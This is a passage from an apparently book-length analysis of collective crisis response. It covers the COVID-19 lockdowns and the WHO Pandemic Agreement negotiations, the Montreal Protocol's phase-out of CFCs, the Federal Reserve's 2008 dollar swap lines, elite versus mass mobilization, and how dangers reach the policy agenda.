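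Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone records to count visits to more than two million American businesses, comparing nearby places under different rules. Visits fell by 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, but legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of this. Most people stayed away by choice, and they avoided crowded shops more than quiet ones. Governments could change daily life quickly in part because people wanted to protect themselves. Self-protection demands less than wartime sacrifice, and it worked best where self-interest and the public interest coincided. Young people at low risk had to give up more for other people's benefit, and so did anyone who could not afford to stay at home.

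### Did governments keep what they had learned?

Health officials speak of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments fund preparedness during an outbreak and cut the funding soon after. During the influenza pandemic of 2009, the United States handed out much of its reserve of protective masks and never fully replaced them. France held about a billion surgical masks around that time, but just over a tenth as many at the start of 2020. Nobody noticed the difference in an ordinary year, so ministers could save money by letting the stock run down.

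Governments sometimes do prepare after an outbreak. After MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first commercial test for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than twenty confirmed cases. In the United States, a faulty official test and slow approval of alternatives held back testing for most of that month. CEPI exists because governments were dissatisfied with the slow search for a vaccine during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

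After COVID-19, governments agreed on some reforms. In 2024 they amended WHO's rules to create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and on 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted a new Pandemic Agreement. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement does not let WHO order any country to impose restrictions or vaccinate its people.

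The agreement is also not yet in force, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. In May 2026 the negotiators ran out of time and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

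The dispute is about whether countries must share pathogen data before they are guaranteed anything in return. A country that publishes a new sequence gives up its bargaining power at once, while the vaccines it hopes for may be a year away. Indonesia refused to share bird flu samples in 2007 because its people could not have afforded the vaccines that foreign firms might make from them. When scientists in South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. Developing countries therefore want users of the data to sign enforceable contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries favour anonymous access to sequences. Critics object that nobody can hold an anonymous user to a promise. The case for open access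 is also reasonable, because registration and contracts could slow the researchers who need the data first.

The two sides moved somewhat closer in September but did not reach agreement. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The two sides met again in November and still did not finish. They now aim to present the annex to WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (13 November 2026). By then more than seven years will have passed since the alarm of January 2020, and the agreement will still need sixty ratifications.

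The United States will not be among the first sixty countries to ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement. It left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and had been its largest funder. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The first COVID-19 vaccine that Britain authorised used mRNA.

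New money for preparedness has been modest. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Second 100 Day Mission Implementation Report* lists $1.6 billion in pledges for the Pandemic Fund, which governments created in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and control outbreaks. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside funding, so the first pledges would have covered about eight weeks of the gap.

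### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out that hardly anyone in January 2020 would have predicted what happened in March. Governments of every kind closed schools, shut borders and paid millions of people to stay at home, and most citizens went along with it. They did this without a world authority or a common plan, and official measures of preparedness did little to predict which countries would do well. Scientists produced a vaccine in a quarter of the previous record time. The optimist can conclude that latent control was much larger than experts had supposed, and that much of it required no agreement between states. A government unsure what to do could watch its neighbours, and a vaccine developed by one group of researchers could protect people anywhere. On this view, the failures of joint action were serious but secondary. COVAX was improvised in a few months and still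 delivered nearly two billion doses, so a second attempt could build on it.

A pessimist would reply that COVID-19 was an unusually easy danger to mobilize against. It spread within weeks, filled hospitals in rich countries and threatened the politicians who had to respond, and people had known for centuries that keeping apart slows infection. Even so, most governments wasted the month in which action would have been easiest. They then passed up a bargain that would have benefited nearly everyone. In May 2021 two IMF economists, Ruchir Agarwal and Gita Gopinath, proposed a $50 billion programme to vaccinate at least 40 per cent of every country by the end of the year and 60 per cent by the middle of 2022. They expected it to add about $9 trillion to world output by 2025, so it would have paid for itself even if they had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. The world could afford it, since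 it cost about 0.3 per cent of what governments announced for their separate fiscal measures. Governments did not fund it in time to meet the first target.

The pessimist is right about joint action, and the low cost of the IMF plan makes it hard to blame a lack of resources. The world had no way to decide jointly, and each government had to answer to voters who wanted to be vaccinated first. But the optimist's evidence about national action still holds, and calling that action "parallel" understates it, because countries that acted alone still learned from one another. Neither reading can settle how much of this capacity remains. Scientists know more than they did in 2019, and officials have practice. But people may still resent the restrictions when the next pandemic comes, and fewer may be willing to stay at home if their government asks them to again.

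## Why did the world act quickly on the ozone layer?

Governments acted together to protect the ozone layer three decades before they failed to do the same against COVID-19. The layer, a region of the upper atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents, were destroying it. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. Every country eventually joined the treaty, and according to its United Nations office, the Ozone Secretariat, they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

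### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone, though nobody had yet observed any such loss. They argued that CFCs hardly break down in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up to where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more.

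American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted. Sweden and the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, and Canada and Norway followed. The European Community, whose firms exported CFCs, asked only for a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols. World production dipped, but it was growing again by the early 1980s because of other uses. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks but not to any cuts.

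Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the early 1970s. The survey had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

Formal negotiations on cutting CFCs began in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their own deadline forward to the start of 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010.

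| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis to treaty | 13 years |
| Report of the ozone hole to treaty | 28 months |
| Start of formal negotiations to treaty | 9 months |
| Treaty to phase-out in richer countries | 8 years |
| Treaty to phase-out in poorer countries | 22 years |

The world took thirteen years to get from hypothesis to treaty, more than twice as long as Britain took to rearm. But the negotiations were fast, and so was the phase-out in richer countries, which had to replace the ozone-depleting gases in millions of products.

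The world acted quickly after 1987 partly because of the treaty's design. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. In practice they have decided by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Hauser and colleagues found a similar advantage in the laboratory when a vote bound every player.

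### Did the ozone hole move the negotiators?

Writers disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. Popular accounts treat it as the shock that produced the agreement, which Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). He recalled that the delegates set the hole aside because the models of the time had not predicted it and scientists disagreed about its cause. Some suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), by Edward Parson, also gives the hole a smaller part than popular accounts do. It credits a 1986 international scientific assessment, which made it hard for any delegation to deny that continued growth in CFCs would do serious damage. By contrast, the political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole created a sense of crisis in which caution seemed reasonable,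 even though delegates kept it off the agenda.

The dates support Benedick on one point. The aircraft expedition that firmly tied the hole to chlorine announced its findings two weeks after the signing, so negotiators could not have used them as proof. The treaty's terms also support him. Halving CFC use would still have let chlorine build up in the atmosphere, and governments that believed CFCs had already opened a hole over a continent would probably have wanted deeper cuts. But Litfin's claim is about mood, and meeting minutes are poor evidence of mood. Whatever its cause, an ozone loss far larger than any model had predicted gave people a reason to distrust reassuring models.

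The ozone hole's influence on the tightening of the treaty is much easier to see. Governments had agreed to the original 50 per cent cut on the basis of a forecast. By March 1988 scientists had linked the hole to CFCs and found ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere. A little over two years later, governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

### A small industry with somewhere to go

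A handful of chemical companies in the United States, western Europe and Japan made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Governments could therefore stop most of the pollution by regulating a few firms, without bankrupting any of them or having to change the habits of every household with a refrigerator.

Substitutes for CFCs existed or could be developed. Spray cans could use other propellants, which were often cheaper. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder because the alternatives chemists had identified would cost several times as much. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new American regulation began to seem unlikely. In 1986 it estimated that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if there was demand. No customer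 would pay the higher price while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed a ban on CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. The wartime toolmakers had been in a similar position until the government guaranteed them buyers.

DuPont changed its position in steps. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health, but disputed that such evidence existed. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit. In early March 1988 its chief executive refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop.

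Self-interest explains much of this. DuPont feared lawsuits. It also feared an American law that would bind it but not its European rivals, and a treaty would prevent that. It expected to do well in the market for substitutes, too. But DuPont already had all these motives at the start of March 1988, when it refused. The new evidence best explains why DuPont reversed its position when it did, though a company with no substitute to sell might have kept disputing that evidence.

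### Why countries joined

Countries usually have reason to leave the cost of a global problem to others. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States had little such reason here. He relies on estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency of what the treaty's cuts would cost Americans and what they would gain, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
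|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force worldwide | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| United States makes the same cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

If the United States had cut ozone-depleting chemicals alone, its benefits would have been about 65 times the cost. Most of the benefit lies far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on how economists value lives and discount later years, but even a tenth of it would be more than six times the cost. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Sunstein cites estimates of $325 billion in American costs and $12 billion in American benefits.

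Other countries had weaker incentives. Skin cancer mainly threatens pale-skinned populations, and a country that stayed outside the treaty could have made cheap CFCs for export. The treaty therefore barred members from buying CFCs from outsiders, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions made the treaty self-enforcing.

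To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a country would gain 10 by staying out but lose 40 if the whole world refused to trade with it in these goods. If members account for a share *s* of the market, a country that stays out loses 40*s*, so each country does better by joining only once *s* is above one quarter. The treaty came into force only when at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In this example, an outsider would already have been losing about 27 on the first day. The threat to restrict trade was also believable, because if members had kept buying from outsiders, production would have moved abroad and their own sacrifice would have been wasted.

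Trade restrictions work less well against a country with a huge market of its own. China and India had contributed little to the damage but expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and neither signed in 1987. The 1990 agreement created a Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

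The fund is still running. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money. That is about $232 million a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the outside funding that WHO and the World Bank thought poorer countries needed to prepare for pandemics.

### How scientists caught a breach

Since 2010, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that the gas's concentration in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They calculated that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam makers in China who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper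 than the legal alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the breach.

The illegal production had gone on for about six years before scientists published the evidence, and it largely ended within two years after that. Researchers could locate it only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no such stations, and at the November 2026 meeting governments could not agree on terms for setting up more of them or on new measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat notes a similar unexplained mismatch between air measurements and countries'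 reports for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty now also covers.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises their 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

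These dates may slip. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent of production, against the usual assumption of 0.5 per cent. They calculate that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). In 2025, American government scientists expected Antarctic ozone to recover in the late 2060s, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). A year later, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gave the 2070s.

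The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, but CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) ranks the 2026 hole seventh largest in 48 years. Unusually strong winds around the Antarctic kept the air cold that year, which helps chlorine destroy ozone. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better measure, and it has fallen by about a third since 2000. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and a NASA scientist quoted by The Pulse of NH estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000.

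### How little it asked of most people

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion over several decades. That is about $90 for each American, or half of one per cent of one year's national income. The country spent more than 40 per cent of its national income on the Second World War in each of the peak years. Nobody had to persuade households to accept rationing or stay at home to protect the ozone layer. They kept their refrigerators and spray cans, and most never noticed that the gas inside had changed.

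The world was also lucky that industry relied mainly on chlorine compounds rather than bromine compounds. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, he thought, an ozone hole might have opened everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

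The ozone case is still the best answer to Murphy's claim that competition decides which technologies people adopt. CFCs were profitable, and a country that gave them up alone would have lost business to its rivals. Governments changed the rules so that keeping CFCs cost more than giving them up, and they did so to reach a goal they had stated beforehand. That is exercised control at close to the level of the species. But it depended on cheap substitutes, a few firms that could profit from the change, and a large country that would have gained even by acting alone. It is therefore weak evidence that governments could do the same when most of their citizens would have to make real sacrifices.

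## Who acts in a crisis, leaders or whole populations?

Societies had latent control both in phasing out CFCs and in fighting the Second World War, but different people held it. Most households never noticed the end of CFCs, while the war changed almost everyone's daily life. In elite coordination, a few officials, experts or firms agree on a response and carry it out. Mass mobilization depends on the work, sacrifice or compliance of much of the population. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask who must agree, who must comply, and who could stop the response by refusing.

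| | Who had to agree | Who had to comply | Who could stop it by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Governments and, in democracies, legislatures | Soldiers, workers, firms and consumers | Large numbers of soldiers or workers |
| COVID-19 restrictions | National and local governments | Almost everyone | Large numbers of ordinary people |
| COVID-19 vaccine development | Governments, firms and regulators | Researchers, factories and trial volunteers | Any regulator or firm, for its own country or vaccine |
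| Ozone treaty | Governments | CFC makers and their industrial customers | A few large producing countries |
| Central banks' dollar loans, 2008 | Central bankers | Banks that borrowed the dollars | The US central bank |

At the elite end of this scale, a single participant may be able to block the whole response. At the other end, one soldier who refuses to fight changes nothing, so soldiers can stop a war only if many refuse together, which brings back Olson's problem. People could undermine a lockdown more easily, because each could go out without consulting anyone. A response can also move along the scale. A few thousand specialists could develop a vaccine, but it saved lives only when millions of people agreed to have it.

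Leaders don't always act first in a mass response. Soviet workers began moving factories before Moscow told them to, and most Americans who stayed away from shops in the spring of 2020 did so by choice.

### Half a trillion dollars by telephone

The dollar loans of 2008 are about as close to pure elite coordination as a large crisis response can get. Before the crisis, European and Asian banks had borrowed dollars short-term to buy longer-term assets, including American mortgages. From August 2007 their lenders became reluctant to renew the loans. The banks' home central banks could create euros or won, but not dollars. The historian Adam Tooze reports in *The secret history of the banking crisis* (Prospect, 2017) that large European banks had to keep renewing $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion of short-term dollar debt. The former American officials Sheets, Truman and Lowery report in *The Federal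 Reserve's Swap Lines* (2018) that the euro area's central banks held only about $200 billion in foreign currency.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded with swap lines, which are agreements to exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange at the same rate. *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System* (Broz, 2014) describes the first swap with the European Central Bank (ECB). The Federal Reserve exchanged $10 billion for €6.93 billion, and the ECB lent the dollars to banks in the euro area. The two central banks returned each other's money 28 days later, and the ECB paid about $36 million in interest, an annual rate of 4.65 per cent. If a bank had failed to repay, the ECB would have borne the loss.

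The Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee approved the first swap lines in December 2007, with limits of $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for the Swiss central bank. One member, William Poole, voted against them because both banks already held large reserves. The limits had risen to $67 billion in total by 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The next day the committee voted unanimously to let a three-member subcommittee enlarge the lines and open new ones as needed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008). The chairman, Ben Bernanke, had asked for authority without a limit, joking that he now had "my own bazooka", according to a transcript reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008*.

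On 29 September the full Federal Open Market Committee met by telephone at nine in the morning. The transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008), lists ten voting members, all of whom voted to raise the total limit on swap lines with other central banks from $290 billion to $620 billion. Staff planned to announce the increase at ten. Two weeks later the Federal Reserve removed the limits for the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. By the end of October it had swap lines with fourteen central banks.

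Foreign central banks owed about $583 billion at the peak in December 2008, and they repaid all of it with interest. Estimates of total lending during the crisis range from $4.5 trillion to $10 trillion, probably because they count renewals differently. A bank that borrows a billion dollars overnight and renews the loan every day for a month can appear to have borrowed thirty billion. The peak is a better measure of how much help the banks needed.

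The Federal Reserve's swap lines seem to have worked, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Sheets and colleagues cite research in which the extra cost of borrowing dollars fell substantially only after the Federal Reserve removed the limits on the lines. South Korea had spent heavily from its reserves without calming its markets, and regained some stability only after it obtained a line. The evidence for other emerging economies is weaker, because borrowing costs had begun to fall before the announcement and also fell in countries that received no line.

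In March 2020, while governments were competing for masks, central banks returned to the dollar swap lines they had used in 2008. Five of the lines had been permanent since 2013, and the Federal Reserve reopened the other nine in a single announcement. Six of the nine had limits of $60 billion each and three had limits of $30 billion each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), in *COVID-19: Federal Reserve Support for Foreign Central Banks*. Borrowing through the lines rose from almost nothing on 18 March to $449 billion on 27 May, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*. Central bankers had kept what they learned in 2008 far better than health ministries had kept their masks, partly because a dormant agreement between two central banks needs no warehouse and has no expiry date.

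### How little the public had to agree

Congress did not vote on any of these loans. The Federal Reserve relied on its ordinary power to trade in financial markets, not its emergency powers. *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, doubts that the ordinary power covers these loans. Before the committee approved lines for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, Bernanke consulted the secretaries of the Treasury and of state. The Federal Reserve announced each line publicly but did not disclose which private banks received the money. Transcripts of the meetings came out in early 2014.

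A few hours after the telephone vote of 29 September, the House of Representatives voted 228 to 205 against a $700 billion plan to rescue the financial system, despite pleas from President Bush and congressional leaders. PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008) mentions protests from voters. MPR News' *An array of forces lined up against bailout* (2008) counts 13 "no" votes among the 19 members most at risk of losing their seats, or 68 per cent, compared with 53 per cent of the whole House.

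On the same day, ten officials more than doubled a programme of loans to foreign central banks, known as swap lines, and elected representatives blocked a domestic rescue of similar size. The procedures explain much of the difference, but the two measures also carried different risks. The rescue plan would have spent taxpayers' money on assets of doubtful value, while the swap lines were short-term loans to some of the safest borrowers. Congress passed a revised rescue four days later.

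### What people gain when leaders need them

A government that needs mass sacrifice may have to offer something in return. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that rich countries came to tax the rich heavily for this reason. When a state conscripts the young and mostly poor to fight, people demand that it conscript wealth too.

Their main evidence is the top rate of income tax. *Taxation as Compensation*, in The New Rambler Review, reports that this rate rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War. Countries that stayed out, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, raised their top rates much less. Sweden and the Netherlands also gave many more people the vote around this time, so the comparison helps separate the effect of war from that of democracy. A separate study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, summarized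 in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), reaches the same conclusion. She counts a war as a mass mobilization if more than 2 per cent of the population served in the military.

A top tax rate can exaggerate how much the rich paid. The top American rate reached 77 per cent in 1918, but it applied only to income above a million dollars. Governments at war also needed money far more urgently than neutral ones, so the rich may have paid more because they had more to take. Fairness and the need for revenue probably worked together, since a government that wants a lot of money quickly will look for a tax that most people find fair.

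People who sacrifice in a war also don't always gain politically from it. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to eighteen countries and argue that war causes class conflict, because the rich expect to lose wealth in the war and want lower taxes. They find that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. People also have much less bargaining power when the state can coerce them. Soviet citizens gave up more than Americans or Britons in the Second World War without gaining any more say over their government.

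The swap lines required no sacrifice from the public, so no comparable bargain followed. Scheve and Stasavage do not expect the high wartime tax rates on the rich to return. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, one of them says that drones and professional soldiers are likely to replace mass armies. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their later book, notes that they think the argument for taxing the rich could still apply wherever the state has treated people unequally in other ways. Bank rescues did not bring back anything like wartime rates, though they seem an obvious example of such unequal treatment.

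### Do people panic?

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that people rarely panic, but officials sometimes keep the public out because they expect it to panic. Enrico Quarantelli, who began this work around 1950, concluded that people occasionally flee in panic, typically when they think they are trapped and the last way out is closing, but much more often stay and help. Schneier, in *Elite Panic*, quotes Rebecca Solnit, whose book *A Paradise Built in Hell* describes the communities that form after disasters. She says decades of cautious research left the field's leading scholars with great confidence in ordinary people and a low opinion of the authorities.

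Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that elites may fear that the public will panic, cause it to panic, or panic themselves. They draw partly on their own research on the anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing the bacteria to American politicians and journalists. The idea fits other cases. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looters while people were still stranded in the water. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's mayor urged residents to go about their lives, and later said that he had wanted to avoid panic. Such fears can damage latent control directly, since people cannot respond to a danger that officials have played down.

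However, Clarke and Chess call their own argument "evocative, not definitive", and their examples cannot show how often officials behave this way. The telephone call of 29 September 2008 is an example against their argument, because the officials on it were frightened for good reason and still acted promptly. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* offers an explanation that does not assume leaders are worse than other people. It is that people judge leaders on events that leaders can neither control nor fully see.

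The optimistic findings about ordinary people also have limits. During the New York blackout of July 1977, looters and vandals damaged more than 1,600 shops in a single night. In the spring of 2020, shoppers emptied supermarket shelves. Most of the disasters studied were sudden, local and short, and neighbours who share food for a week may not keep doing so for a year.

Bank runs suggest that experts and ordinary people alike are more likely to cooperate in a crisis when they don't fear being the last to protect themselves. When savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, in September 2007, professional investors had already stopped lending to it. Prospect's account blames the collapse on those investors, and only 23 per cent of the bank's funding came from ordinary deposits. The investors may have been acting rationally rather than panicking, because a lender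 who expects others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. After an earthquake, by contrast, a person who helps to dig out a neighbour loses little if nobody else helps.

### Whose control is it?

Elite coordination is often the better way to respond to a danger. It can be faster, it requires less of people, and it does not depend on millions of them trusting one another. But a society that comes to rely on it may remain able to act while most of its members have no part in doing so.

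Suppose the town behind the levee installs a floodgate that three engineers can close from a control room. The town is now safer than when it needed three hundred people with sandbags. It still has latent control over floods, but most of its residents have less control than before. If the engineers decide to save the business district by letting the river into the poorer streets, residents can't stop them by refusing to carry sandbags. Residents may also forget how to build a sandbag wall together, which they would need to do if the gate jammed.

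The choice of countries for swap lines raises a similar worry. Broz finds that the best single predictor of whether a country received one was how much large American banks had at stake there, which accounted for 59 per cent of the variation. This does not prove that the Federal Reserve was favouring the banks, because their losses abroad could also spread the crisis to everyone else in the United States. Federal Reserve officials had a duty to Americans and acted on it. But Chile, Indonesia and Peru asked for lines and did not get them, and their citizens had no say in the decision.

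One reply is that elites act within limits set by the reaction they expect, so the public keeps what Pettit calls virtual control. The 2008 crisis offers some evidence for this. Foreign central banks usually paid more for dollars than American banks paid at the Federal Reserve's lending window, and Sheets and colleagues recall that this was "politically appealing". The committee set strict standards for emerging economies and approved only four. The committee also depended on legislators more than the telephone vote suggests. In early October, Congress let the Federal Reserve pay interest on the money banks held with it, which made it better able to lend without losing control of interest rates.

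But officials who expect anger can change what they do or hide it, and only the first gives the public any control. Like Pettit's rider, who has to watch the horse, the public has to see what officials are doing. Tooze argues that the Federal Reserve said as little as it decently could about the swap lines and never explained their global role. Broz quotes a report that only two people at each of the Fed's twelve regional banks could see how much the Fed was lending to foreign banks.

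In July 2012, after more of the facts had come out, the House voted 327 to 98 to open the Federal Reserve's dealings with foreign central banks to congressional scrutiny. Party leaders in the Senate blocked the bill, and in October 2013 the Federal Reserve made five of the swap lines permanent. The bill also covered domestic monetary policy, so the vote was not only about the loans, and many voters might have approved of them if someone had explained that they were safe and profitable. Still, the vote was a weak limit on the Federal Reserve, because it came four years after the loans and changed nothing. The swap lines did not depend on the public's help, so the public could not withhold it during the crisis, as soldiers and workers can.

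## Why do some dangers never trigger mobilization?

Leaders and populations cannot respond to a danger that has escaped their attention, and no society can attend to every danger at once. Bacteria that resist antibiotics kill more than a million people a year, yet no government has converted its factories or closed its schools because of them. Some dangers never get much attention, and others get it briefly, when nobody has a plan ready or the power to carry one out.

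### How problems reach the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three "streams" that run through government largely independently. The first is problems, conditions that people have come to think somebody should fix. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists draft and argue over, often for years before any politician wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Governments make major changes when the three come together, usually because an advocate attaches an existing proposal to a newly pressing problem while politicians are receptive. These openings are often short, so an advocate who starts drafting after a disaster may finish too late.

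A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes a problem onto the agenda, can create such an opening. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reports that most such events changed which issues dominated the debate. What happened next depended on the kind of event and on which groups were active in the field, since some groups try to widen an issue and others to contain it.

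The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Oil spill legislation had been stuck for fourteen years, and Birkland concludes that public outrage over the visible damage ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Congress could act within seventeen months partly because it had been arguing over draft bills since the 1970s.

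Hurricanes had less effect on prevention than earthquakes did. According to a summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland found that earthquake policy centred on reducing future damage, while hurricane policy centred on relief. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses in both fields talked mostly about relief at congressional hearings about a particular disaster. The difference arose at hearings that no single disaster had prompted, where earthquake witnesses discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage but hurricane witnesses still talked about relief.

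Hurricanes strike American coasts far more often than destructive earthquakes strike American cities, so the number of disasters can't explain why earthquake policy made more progress on prevention. Birkland credits the broad and cohesive coalition behind earthquake policy, which kept working on prevention between disasters. Forecasts may also explain part of the difference, since they let people flee a hurricane and so make stronger buildings seem less urgent. Hurricanes still got plenty of attention, but the field lacked people with an agreed proposal, and a government has little to decide on without one.

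An earlier industrial disaster had even less effect in the long run. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the additive's maker suspended sales. Some public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. But they had little evidence about low doses, and no federal agency had the power to ban leaded petrol. In January 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists did most of the research on the subject.

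### Creeping crises

Many dangers produce no event as dramatic as an oil spill. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying attention and gets too little response from the authorities. They distinguish it from a chronic problem such as poverty because it is new and uncertain and could disrupt a whole society. Antibiotic resistance is one of their examples.

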